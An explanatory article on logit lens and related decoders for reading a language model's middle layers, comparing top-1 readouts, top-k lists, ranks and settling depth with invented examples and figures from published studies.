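# Top-k and top-1 logit lens readouts: what a ranked list shows about a language model's middle layers

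## How a middle layer is turned into a ranked list of words

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a large language model partway through its computation. The model is a stack of layers, and it normally converts its internal numbers into a probability for every possible next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the numbers of a middle layer, which gives a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary at that layer. The ranking has tens of thousands of entries, too many to read for every layer, so researchers keep only the top. A top-1 readout keeps the first entry, and a top-k readout keeps the first k entries in order, usually with their probabilities. The longer list sometimes contains an informative word that never ranks first, but it can also contain noise.

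### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 250,000. Long words take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that brings the logit lens to non-experts. A ranking of tokens can therefore show a long name only as one of its pieces.

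The model holds a vector, a list of numbers, at each token position of the input. In the largest GPT-2 the vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes an update from two sources: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network that works on one position at a time. The layer then adds its update to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. With h_l for its value after layer l, and f_l for the update that layer l computes:

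h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Three operations follow the last layer. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size; in many recent models it divides the vector by its root-mean-square length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, the inner product of its row with the normalised vector. That score is the token's logit. Softmax, finally, turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

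p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another token's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2.3 higher is about ten times as probable. The model computes these probabilities at every position of the input, and the next token of the text is chosen from those at the last position.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains why, in models with root-mean-square normalisation, the ranking depends only on the inner product between the residual stream vector and a fixed direction for each token. The normalisation divides every logit by the same positive number, and softmax preserves order, so neither changes the ranking. The divisor does affect the probabilities, because it scales the gaps between logits. Two layers can therefore rank the vocabulary identically but give the first token very different probabilities.

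### The logit lens and why it partly works

The logit lens applies these same operations to the residual stream at a middle layer:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The final vector equals h_l plus the updates of all later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those updates to zero, so the readout is the prediction the model would make without them.

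The logit lens got its name and popularity from a 2020 blog post on GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A commenter on the post pointed to a paper that had used essentially the same technique on the model BERT a few months earlier. It is not obvious that the method should work. nostalgebraist imagines a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates the vector in an arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would produce gibberish from any middle layer because it is fitted to the last layer's coordinates.

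Two facts about real models make this less likely. First, each layer only adds to the stream, so it can pass the vector on unchanged by adding nothing, and the coordinates tend to stay the same unless training favours changing them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, adds a condition about architecture. Most current models normalise only the copy of the vector that enters each sublayer and leave the stream itself untouched. In networks that normalise the stream after each sublayer, applying just the final normalisation and the output step no longer works, and the method needs an extension.

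This argument shows only that the output step can partly read a middle layer, because training does not require middle layers to be readable that way. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which uses the lens to study how models choose between scripts, warns that the probabilities are poorly calibrated, above all in early layers, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers. Implementations also differ in how they normalise the vector, which can affect the order of the tokens. The 2020 post, for example, left out the learned weight on each coordinate.

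The post presents the same activations in three ways. The first is a grid of layers against token positions. Each cell shows the top guess, is coloured by that guess's logit, and is outlined if the guess matches the model's final top guess. nostalgebraist calls this top-1 readout "a reductive window on the full distributions". The second view takes the token ranked first at the last layer and gives its rank at every earlier layer. A token ranked third or tenth out of 50,257 is already near the top, but the first view doesn't show this.

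The third view compares whole distributions by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part:

KL(final ‖ layer l) = Σ_w p_final(w) ln( p_final(w) / p_l(w) )

In the post's plots, this number falls fairly smoothly with depth. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, so it is not a distance. After readers pointed this out, nostalgebraist added plots that compare each layer with the input instead.

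### An invented example

The following example is invented. The prompt is "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", the vocabulary has six tokens, and the model has four layers. Each row gives the logit lens distribution at the prompt's last position, sorted by probability.

| Layer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the .40 | city .25 | France .12 | Rome .09 | Paris .08 | Lyon .06 |
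| 2 | the .30 | France .28 | city .15 | Paris .14 | Rome .07 | Lyon .06 |
| 3 | Paris .34 | France .33 | the .12 | Lyon .09 | city .07 | Rome .05 |
| 4 | Paris .80 | Lyon .08 | the .05 | Rome .03 | city .025 | France .015 |

The top-1 readout is the first column: "the", "the", "Paris", "Paris". It shows only a filler word before layer 3 and the answer from layer 3 on, and "France" never appears. The top-2 readout adds the second column, where "France" appears at layers 2 and 3. This is what we would expect if the model first identified the country and then its capital, though the table can't establish that the model works this way. At layer 3, the logit for "France" is only 0.03 below the logit for "Paris".

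The other two views from the 2020 post do not reveal France either. Across the four layers, the rank of the final answer, Paris, is 5, 4, 1 and 1, and the KL divergence from the final distribution is 1.64, 1.21, 0.54 and 0 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Both show movement towards Paris between layers 1 and 2, where the top-1 readout does not change. But the rank view tracks only the final answer, and the divergence combines all six tokens into one number. To find France, a researcher has to print more than the top token, or already suspect France and look up its rank, which is 3, 2, 2 and 6.

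Real readouts can look similar. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the readout of the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" ranks France first and Paris third.

### Two other decoders

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a response to failures of the logit lens on models other than GPT-2. On BLOOM and OPT-125M the lens often put the input token itself in first place, in more than half the layers. It also had a bias: averaged over much text, it gave certain tokens more probability than the final layer gave them. On GPT-Neo-2.7B Belrose and colleagues put the gap between the two average distributions at 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For scale, the same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model of the Pythia family. Their remedy is an affine map for each layer, a matrix A_l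 and a constant vector b_l, ahead of the usual output step:

TunedLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The constant b_l stands in for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer, because the coordinates gradually change with depth. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The resulting readouts were much less biased than the logit lens's and predicted text better at every depth.

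The drawback of that training target is that a perfect tuned lens would print the bottom row of the invented table at every layer, with France always in last place. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden arithmetic, sets the tuned lens aside because it is biased towards the eventual output, and an intermediate value is by construction not the output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) keeps to the logit lens for a related reason. It studies how close each layer is to a state from which one can already read the answer, not what further processing would produce.

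The Jacobian lens corrects for changing coordinates without aiming at the final distribution. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small nudge to the residual stream at layer l and position t. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this shift to first order. They average it over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

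J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Because the average includes later positions, a high rank means that the state tends to promote the word at some point, not necessarily as the next token. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens finds interpretable words that the logit lens does not. They also found that, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the output, and they rated it less useful than either of the other lenses for finding such steps.

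The Jacobian lens gives noisy readouts in roughly the first third of a model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also points to a gap in its justification. A Jacobian describes a network only near the point where it is computed, but the lens applies a single average to every state. In one informal test on GPT-2, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, it scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. None of the three readouts can establish that the model uses the words listed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, class the logit lens and the tuned lens as correlational. J_l is computed from causal effects, but only an intervention can test what a given state does on a given prompt.

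### Decoder and list length are separate choices

The choice of lens is independent of the choice of k, the number of tokens kept. The lens determines the whole ranking, because it fixes the direction against which each token's score measures the residual stream. The value of k determines only how much of that ranking a researcher prints or counts. A longer list therefore contains any shorter list from the same lens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), for example, stores the 256 most probable tokens at every layer and derives its top-1 readout from them. However, a logit lens list of any length does not contain the order that the Jacobian lens would give.

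*Silent Dissent* (2026) examines whether models that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It uses the same k for the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, counting a hit when a relevant token is in the top 100. In vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, that is only the top 0.04 to 0.08 per cent.

The choice of decoder matters more for some models, layers and tokens than for others. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) recorded the probability each lens gave to the token that a Qwen model emitted next, counting it only when the token was among the eight listed. For the same activations at layer 36, in the middle of the network, the average was .003 with the logit lens and .019 with the Jacobian lens. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to a small Gemma model given one prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider"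 becomes visible after layer 26 with the logit lens, and "Spiders" at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens.

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens gave similar results on the arithmetic in *Reading Between the Dots*. The prompts required DeepSeek V3 to recall two numbers and add them, and the test kept only the highest-ranked integer token, a top-1 readout restricted to integers. At the best layer and position for each value, the logit lens ranked the first number highest in 78.7 per cent of 244 correctly answered examples, and the Jacobian lens did so in 77.5 per cent. The figures were 57.8 and 59.8 per cent for the second number, and 88.5 and 88.1 per cent for the sum.

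## What the single most probable token shows and what it hides

With p_l for the distribution that the lens gives at layer l, the top-1 readout is:

top1_l = argmax_w p_l(w)

At the last layer, the most probable token is the one the model emits under greedy decoding, which always chooses the top-ranked token. At a middle layer, it is the token greedy decoding would choose from the lens's distribution. If the model instead samples its output at random, it can emit a lower-ranked token.

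The top-1 readout requires no choice of k, so nobody can change a result by lengthening the list. It also fits in one cell of a grid of layers and positions, which Lincroft and colleagues describe as the conventional display. A researcher can use this grid to find the layer at which the final answer first becomes the most probable token. Lincroft and colleagues add that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose that rank later, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

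### Agreement and accuracy

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which a layer has the same top token as the last layer. The outlined cells in *interpreting GPT* mark these matches. Agreement is 100 per cent at the last layer by definition, even if the model's predictions are wrong. Some studies use a looser measure. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which examines models that take speech as input, counts a match if the last layer's top token is among a layer's top three. Qwen2.5-Omni reaches 40 per cent in its middle layers by that measure, so its top-1 agreement there is at most 40 per cent.

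Top-1 accuracy measures how often a layer's top token matches the next token in the text, so at the last layer it equals the model's own accuracy. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses "accuracy" for an easier test, in which a layer is correct if the right option's token outranks the tokens of the other three options. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on this test, and the winning option could still be far down the full ranking.

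*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured top-1 accuracy over the whole vocabulary for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text. Balogh numbers the layers from 0. The last column gives the share of positions at which the right token reached the top rank for the first time at that layer.

| Readout after | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First correct here (tuned lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
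| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Layer 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
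| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |

With either lens, most of the improvement comes in the second half of the network. The two lenses agree at the last layer, where the tuned lens has nothing left to correct, but after layer 6 the tuned lens puts the right token first almost twice as often as the logit lens. A low score at a middle layer may therefore be due to the lens. Kongmanee (2025) also notes in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that poor logit lens performance does not mean the right answer is missing from the layer.

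Balogh calls the last column "first lock-in", but the right token does not always stay in first place. It never ranked first at 53.0 per cent of positions. It ranked first at some layer in the other 47.0 per cent, but was still first at the end in only 39.0 per cent. At the remaining 8 per cent, a later layer replaced it with a wrong token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the tuned lens often ranks frequent tokens first in early layers, so some of these early successes may be luck.

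Accuracy can also rise while the right token becomes less probable on average. Balogh studied the last layer's small network at 77,950 positions where seven particular neurons were all active, where the text tends to be predictable. The network moved the right token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, so top-1 accuracy rose. But the right token's average probability fell by .020. Top-1 accuracy misses any loss of probability that doesn't change which token ranks first.

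### When the answer settles

The settling layer is the first layer from which the top token stays the same as at the last layer. With layers numbered from 1 to L:

ℓ* = the smallest ℓ for which top1_m = top1_L at every layer m from ℓ to L

settling depth = (ℓ* − 1) / (L − 1)

A settling depth of 0 means that the model's final top token ranks first at every layer. A depth of 1 means that the top token changes for the last time at the last layer.

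*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* measured the depth at which tokens settled in six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters as they continued nine prompts by greedy decoding. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. The median depth in gpt-oss-20B was .87. Llama's low figure may reflect the text it generated as well as the model itself. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, not further trained to follow instructions, and in one run of 2,048 tokens it fell into a loop that used only 45 distinct tokens.

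Settling depth is the layer where the top token changes for the last time, which can be well after the answer first becomes the top token. Kongmanee measured this gap using prompts that contain several documents, with only some of the text relevant to the question. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the right answer first became the top token at about the usual layer but took many more layers to settle. The gap was smaller on average when the document was at the beginning or end. Kongmanee presents these results as preliminary.

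The idea of a settling layer is older than these studies. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took readouts just before and just after the small network in each layer. They defined a saturation event as the update that brings the model's final token to first place, where it stays until the last layer. In their illustration, an update changes the ranking from cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear to dog, cat, goat, horse, cow, bear. "Dog" rises from third place to first, which is a saturation event if it stays there. "Cow" falls from first to fifth. They call the largest such fall in an example an elimination event.

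When a layer changes the top token from "cow" to "dog", a top-1 readout doesn't show whether the layer raised the logit of "dog" or lowered that of "cow". To find out, Geva and colleagues split each update into the contributions of individual vectors and looked at the ten largest. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these contributions added an average of 1.3 to the logit of a token that was rising to first place and staying there, and 0.1 to the logit of a token that was losing first place. The old top token was therefore mostly overtaken and hardly pushed down. In the last few layers, however, some contributions strongly lowered the leading token's logit. Balogh likewise found ten neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that suppress wrong candidates.

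The 24-layer GPT-2 settled on its final token in the last layer in 34 per cent of 10,000 examples, and somewhere in the last six layers in 73 per cent. A 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia settled earlier, with only 15 per cent of examples settling in the last layer and almost 14 per cent in layer 3.

Geva and colleagues used this to save computation. If the top token has settled, the model can skip the remaining layers and output that token, a method called early exit. Their rule for predicting when the token had settled skipped 20 per cent of the layers in the 16-layer model, and the token at the exit matched the full model's in 94.1 per cent of cases.

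Later work suggests that newer models offer less room for early exit. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that their middle layers resemble the last layer less than those of older models do. In Qwen2-7B, the top candidates began to overlap with the final ones in later layers, but their relative probabilities were still far from final. To estimate how much an ideal exit rule could save, *Dancing Tokens* gives the share of parameters in the layers above the average settling layer. This share is 7 to 24 per cent in the five models that use all their parameters for every token.

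### Two misreadings of the invented example

In the invented example, the top-1 readout for layers 1 to 4 was "the", "the", "Paris", "Paris". It hides that the shift to "Paris" was gradual and that layer 4 also had an effect.

The probability of Paris rises at every layer, from .08 to .14, .34 and .80, while the probability of "the" falls from .40 to .05. Paris is a fifth as probable as "the" at layer 1, about half as probable at layer 2, nearly three times as probable at layer 3 and sixteen times at layer 4. Paris overtakes "the" at layer 3, where it leads France by only .01. If the logit for France had been only 0.04 higher at that layer, the readout would have been "the", "the", "France", "Paris". It would have shown the apparent intermediate step, and the settling depth would have been 1 instead of .67.

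The largest changes in the table occur at layer 4, where the top token stays the same. The probability of Paris rises by .46, while France falls from .33 to .015 and from second place to last. The gap between their logits grows from 0.03 to about 4, so Paris goes from about as probable as France to more than fifty times as probable. Printing the probability of Paris beside its name would show that something changed at this layer, but not that France fell.

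Large opposing contributions can also cancel within a single layer and leave the top token unchanged. Balogh gave GPT-2 Small a prompt about where astronauts landed in 1969, and "moon" was the top token before the small network in the last layer. Balogh then added that network's output one group of neurons at a time. After the first five neurons, the top token was "the", and after all of them it was "moon" again. Ten of twelve prompts followed this pattern. The real network adds all its neurons' contributions at once, so the intermediate state with "the" on top never occurs in the model, although the opposing contributions do.

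### Tokens that can never come first

"France" never ranked first in the example because another token happened to score higher at each layer. The unembedding could also make it impossible for some tokens to rank first, whatever the hidden state.

Write u_w for the unembedding vector of token w and x for the normalised residual stream vector, so that the token's logit is u_w · x. This assumes that the model adds no separate constant, or bias, to each token's score. Now suppose that the vector of some token c is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors:

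u_c = Σ_i a_i u_i, with every a_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i a_i = 1

Taking the inner product of both sides with x gives:

u_c · x = Σ_i a_i (u_i · x) ≤ max_i (u_i · x)

The score of c is a weighted average of other tokens' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So whatever x is, at least one other token scores at least as high as c. Token c can tie for first but never rank first alone, so its probability can't exceed one half. The vector u_c lies in the convex hull of the other vectors, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The proof makes no assumption about where x comes from, so it applies to the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which all end with the same unembedding.

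A token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors can't rank first alone, but it can rank second. Suppose three tokens have single numbers as vectors, A = 1, B = −1 and C = 0.5, and each token's score is its number times x. C is a weighted average of the other two, with weight .75 on A and .25 on B. If x = 1, the scores are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and −1 for B. If x = −1, they are 1 for B, −0.5 for C and −1 for A. C comes second for every x except 0, where all three tie. Apart from that tie, C would appear in every top-2 readout but never in a top-1 readout.

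A bias can remove the limit. If the model adds 1 to the score of C, then C leads at x = 0.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the result in *Stolen Probability* and looked for its effects in small recurrent language models, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They separated the words inside the convex hull from the rest and recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text. In a model with 50 numbers per vector, this maximum averaged 0.004 per cent for the 500 best-scoring words inside the hull, compared with 44.3 per cent for the 500 best outside it. The relative gap was smaller in a stronger model with 200 numbers per vector, where the averages were 40.0 and 97.3 per cent.

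We can't infer from these results how common such words are. An exact test was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate one and set its threshold to classify at least 1,000 words as inside the hull, which guaranteed that they would find at least that many in any model.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for whether a token can ever come first, which also works when there is a bias term. The test first runs a quick search for a vector x that puts the token first. If the search fails, slower linear programming either finds such a vector or proves that none exists within a generous limit on its size. In the seven language models they tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, every token could come first. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could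 not. Nearly all of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems, one English and one Russian, both rare.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more language models and again found none. The test needs the unembedding matrix, which companies often keep private, but *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to find such tokens from a model's outputs alone.

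The limit is real, but it is unlikely to explain why a particular word never ranks first in a readout. In GPT-2, every token has some vector x that would rank it first, although the model may never produce that vector. Grivas and colleagues found that rare tokens were the hardest to rank first, and they suspect that some are hard for a model to produce even when such a vector exists.

The geometry also restricts the order of the lower-ranked tokens. If the number of entries in a vector is less than the vocabulary size minus one, some complete rankings are impossible. For example, with four tokens and two entries per vector, only 12 of the 24 orderings can occur. GPT-2 has far more tokens than entries per vector, so most orderings of its full vocabulary cannot appear at any layer.

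## Rank as a way to follow a token that is not in first place

A top-1 readout shows nothing about a token until it reaches first place, but the token's rank shows its position at every layer. The rank of token w at layer l is one more than the number of tokens with a higher logit:

rank_l(w) = 1 + (number of tokens v with z_v > z_w)

Tokens with equal logits share the lowest rank number in the tie. Lincroft and colleagues list rank, probability and entropy as the numbers that usually accompany the top token in each cell of a grid.

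Hit at k reduces the rank to a yes or no. A token is a hit at k if its rank is k or better, so it is a hit at 1 only if it ranks first. In the invented example, "France" has ranks 3, 2, 2 and 6 at the four layers. It is never a hit at 1, and it is a hit at 2 in layers 2 and 3. With k = 6 it is a hit at every layer, but so is every other token, because the vocabulary has only six tokens.

### What rank is protected against

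The final normalisation in effect multiplies every logit at a layer by the same positive number c. This does not change any token's rank, because z_v > z_w exactly when c·z_v > c·z_w.

Multiplying the logits by c can change the probabilities a lot, because it raises the ratio between any two of them to the power c. At layer 4 of the invented example, Paris is ten times as probable as Lyon. Doubling all the logits makes it a hundred times as probable and raises Paris from .80 to .98. Halving them makes it about three times as probable and lowers Paris to .48. The order of the six tokens is the same in all three cases.

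Rank is useful because a lens can give a sharper distribution at one layer than at another for reasons unrelated to the token of interest. That sharpness affects the layer at which Paris first exceeds a probability of .5, but not the layer at which it enters the top three. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study that uses internal signals to estimate whether an answer is correct, records the rank of the model's output token at each layer. It describes rank as a more direct proxy than probability for what a decoding algorithm is likely to generate.

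The proof covers only the case where every score is multiplied by the same positive factor. A lens that reads a layer in the wrong coordinates can still reorder the tokens. Suppose token A has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). If the state is (2, 1), A scores 2 and B scores 1. If a middle layer holds the same two numbers in swapped positions, as (1, 2), B ranks first, and multiplying the scores by a positive factor can't restore the order. Real lenses can also rank tokens differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that, in early layers, the tuned lens mostly ranks very common tokens first, while the logit lens mostly ranks rarer ones first.

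Rank also doesn't show how far apart the tokens' probabilities are. In the invented example, France is second at layer 3 with a probability of .33, and Lyon is second at layer 4 with .08. Lyon's probability falls from .09 to .08 between those layers, but it rises from fourth place to second because the probabilities of France and "the" fall further. A rise in rank is therefore not evidence that a layer made the token more probable.

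### One number for many prompts

Experiments usually combine ranks from many prompts, and the choice of summary statistic can change the result. The table compares three invented sets of four ranks. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank, so it equals 1 if the token always comes first.

| Ranks on four prompts | Mean | Median | Mean reciprocal rank | Hit at 1 | Hit at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
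| 1, 1, 1, 9,997 | 2,500 | 1 | .75 | 75% | 75% |
| 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3.5 | 1 | .77 | 75% | 75% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | .50 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the mean of 2,500 is not close to the token's rank on any of the four prompts, and the median of 1 doesn't reflect the failure at all. The failure in the second row is much milder, but only the mean clearly separates the two rows. In the third row, the token is always just behind the top-ranked one, so it has the best mean and hit at 10 but the worst score on every other measure.

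Researchers in link prediction, the task of filling in missing facts in a database, have studied these summaries more closely than logit lens users have. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) describes hit at k as suited to cases where only the first k entries matter, such as a page of search results. Hit at k treats a miss by one place the same as a miss by thousands. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) calls mean reciprocal rank a soft version of hit at k, and cites earlier work that found mean reciprocal rank too flawed to rely on.

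Mean reciprocal rank is a poor choice for studying tokens that seldom rank first in lens readouts, because it depends mostly on first places. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the reciprocal rank by .5, more than a fall from rank 2 to the bottom of any vocabulary. Averaging the logarithms of the ranks is a compromise. It gives a typical rank of about 10 for the first row of the table, 1.8 for the second and 2 for the third.

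Another summary takes the best rank a token reaches at any layer. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) applied it to factual questions put to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, reading the output of each layer's small network instead of the whole residual stream. For the vast majority of questions in its factual set, the true answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer. When it ranked that high but the model still answered wrongly, the study attributed the error to a failure to distinguish the answer from related words.

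The top 1 per cent of 50,000 tokens is 500 places, and taking a token's best rank across many layers makes it easier to reach. If the rankings at 32 layers were independent, a token chosen at random would reach the top 1 per cent at least once more than a quarter of the time. Real layers are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why we need to compare a token's best rank with those of unrelated words.

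### The model's answer and the true answer

A rank curve can track either the model's final answer or the correct one. The final answer always ends at rank 1, even when it is wrong, so the correct answer may never reach rank 1.

*The Hard Decision Layer* gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters 100 questions from each of several benchmarks and ranked only the four option letters, so the ranks run from 1 to 4. At layer 25 of 36, the model's final choice had a mean rank of 1.01 on everyday common-sense questions and 1.05 on graduate-level science questions. At layer 24, the means were 2.42 and 2.22, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order. By this measure, the model's choice was about equally settled on both sets at layer 25, but its accuracy from that layer on averaged .87 on the common-sense questions and .40 on the science questions.

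The rank of the correct answer is easy to confuse with the rank of the model's final choice. A caption in the same paper describes better ranks as concentration on the correct answer, but the paper's formula uses the rank of the option the model finally chooses. On the science questions, the model chose a wrong option 59 times out of 100.

*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracks the rank of the correct answer in Mamba-2, an architecture without standard attention. For questions about capital cities, the right city levelled off at ranks 3 to 5 and never came first. The right answer reached rank 1 on only one prompt, "two plus two equals four", at layer 31. A top-1 readout would record the capital-city prompts as failures, but the ranks show that the right city was near the top of the whole vocabulary. This would be better evidence that the model had identified the right city if other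 capitals ranked much lower on the same prompts.

When a model gets a fact wrong, it helps to follow both the wrong answer and the true one. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined errors on facts that the models otherwise knew. In one of its examples, the wrong answer became readable with the logit lens only in the last two layers. A curve for the wrong answer alone would show little before those layers, even if the true answer had been near the top.

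### First and last crossings

A token can enter the top k, drop out and return. The layer at which it first enters is its first crossing, and the layer from which it stays until the end is its last crossing:

first_k(w) = the smallest l for which rank_l(w) ≤ k

last_k(w) = the smallest l for which rank_m(w) ≤ k at every layer m from l to L

When k = 1 and the token is the model's final answer, the last crossing is the settling layer. "France" in the invented example has a first crossing for k = 2, at layer 2, but no last crossing, because it ends in sixth place. In Balogh's data on GPT-2 Small, the right token sometimes had a first crossing for k = 1 but no last crossing, because it reached first place and then lost it.

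The average layer at which a token first reaches rank 1 can be especially misleading when the token is the true answer. If the true answer reaches rank 1 at layer 8 on ten easy prompts and never does on ninety hard ones, the average is layer 8, which looks early because it leaves out the ninety hard prompts. Tracking the model's final answer instead avoids this problem, since that token always reaches rank 1 by the last layer.

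### The word "plasma"

The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* contains an early example of what a rank curve adds. In it, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that begins by explaining that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter. A second sentence repeats the phrase "when people say", and the obvious next word is "plasma". GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word became the top guess only in the last few layers.

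The top-1 readout doesn't show whether "plasma" had been climbing the list all along. The rank view showed that it stayed far down the list until the very end, which surprised nostalgebraist because the repeated phrase is easy to see in the input.

The opposite pattern is also conceivable. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe a 12-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B and should continue with C. The token C enters the top 20 at layer 6 and climbs steadily to first place at the last layer. They use this example to illustrate what the lens may reveal and report no measurement of it. In a top-1 readout, it could look just like the "plasma" case, with the right token appearing only at the end.

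Although "plasma" rose late at this position, GPT-2 may have kept the word at an earlier one. A rank describes only one position, and attention can fetch information from an earlier position at a late layer. In an addendum, nostalgebraist tracked the rank of an input token, the first "plasma" in the passage, at its own position and found it strikingly well preserved. Other input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, still fairly near the top of a list of 50,257.

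nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. The evidence is mixed. In a different passage, the pieces "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance, which does not fit the guess. Three commas in one passage followed clearly different curves, so the identity of the token cannot be the whole explanation. The plots of input tokens also use a colour scale that runs to rank 1,000, whereas the scale for output tokens stops at 100, so similar colours do not mean similar ranks.

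### Easy words, hard words and long names

The plasma example is a single prompt. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025, revised 2026) measured first crossings on a large scale in four open models from 2019 to 2024: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. All its ranks come from the tuned lens.

The first experiment sorted predictions by part of speech. For each category, each model received the openings of 100,000 Wikipedia passages, cut off at random points, and predicted the next word. A language-processing tool classified that word as a determiner (such as "the"), a preposition or similar word, a punctuation mark, an adjective, a verb or a noun. The researchers recorded the first layer at which the predicted token crossed each of several rank thresholds, and averaged the results.

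In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, which each have 32 layers, determiners first reached rank 1 near layer 5 on average, while adjectives, verbs and nouns did so near layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached rank 1 much earlier than these content words.

This result is good evidence that function words need fewer layers, but weaker evidence about how the model arrives at them. The tuned lens often ranks common tokens first in early layers, so an early "the" may be a lucky guess, and it still counts as a crossing if the final prediction is "the". The model therefore may not have worked out by layer 5 that a determiner must follow. Last crossings are a partial check, because they exclude guesses that a later layer replaces, and they gave the same contrast between the two kinds of word. However, they still include default guesses that no later layer changes.

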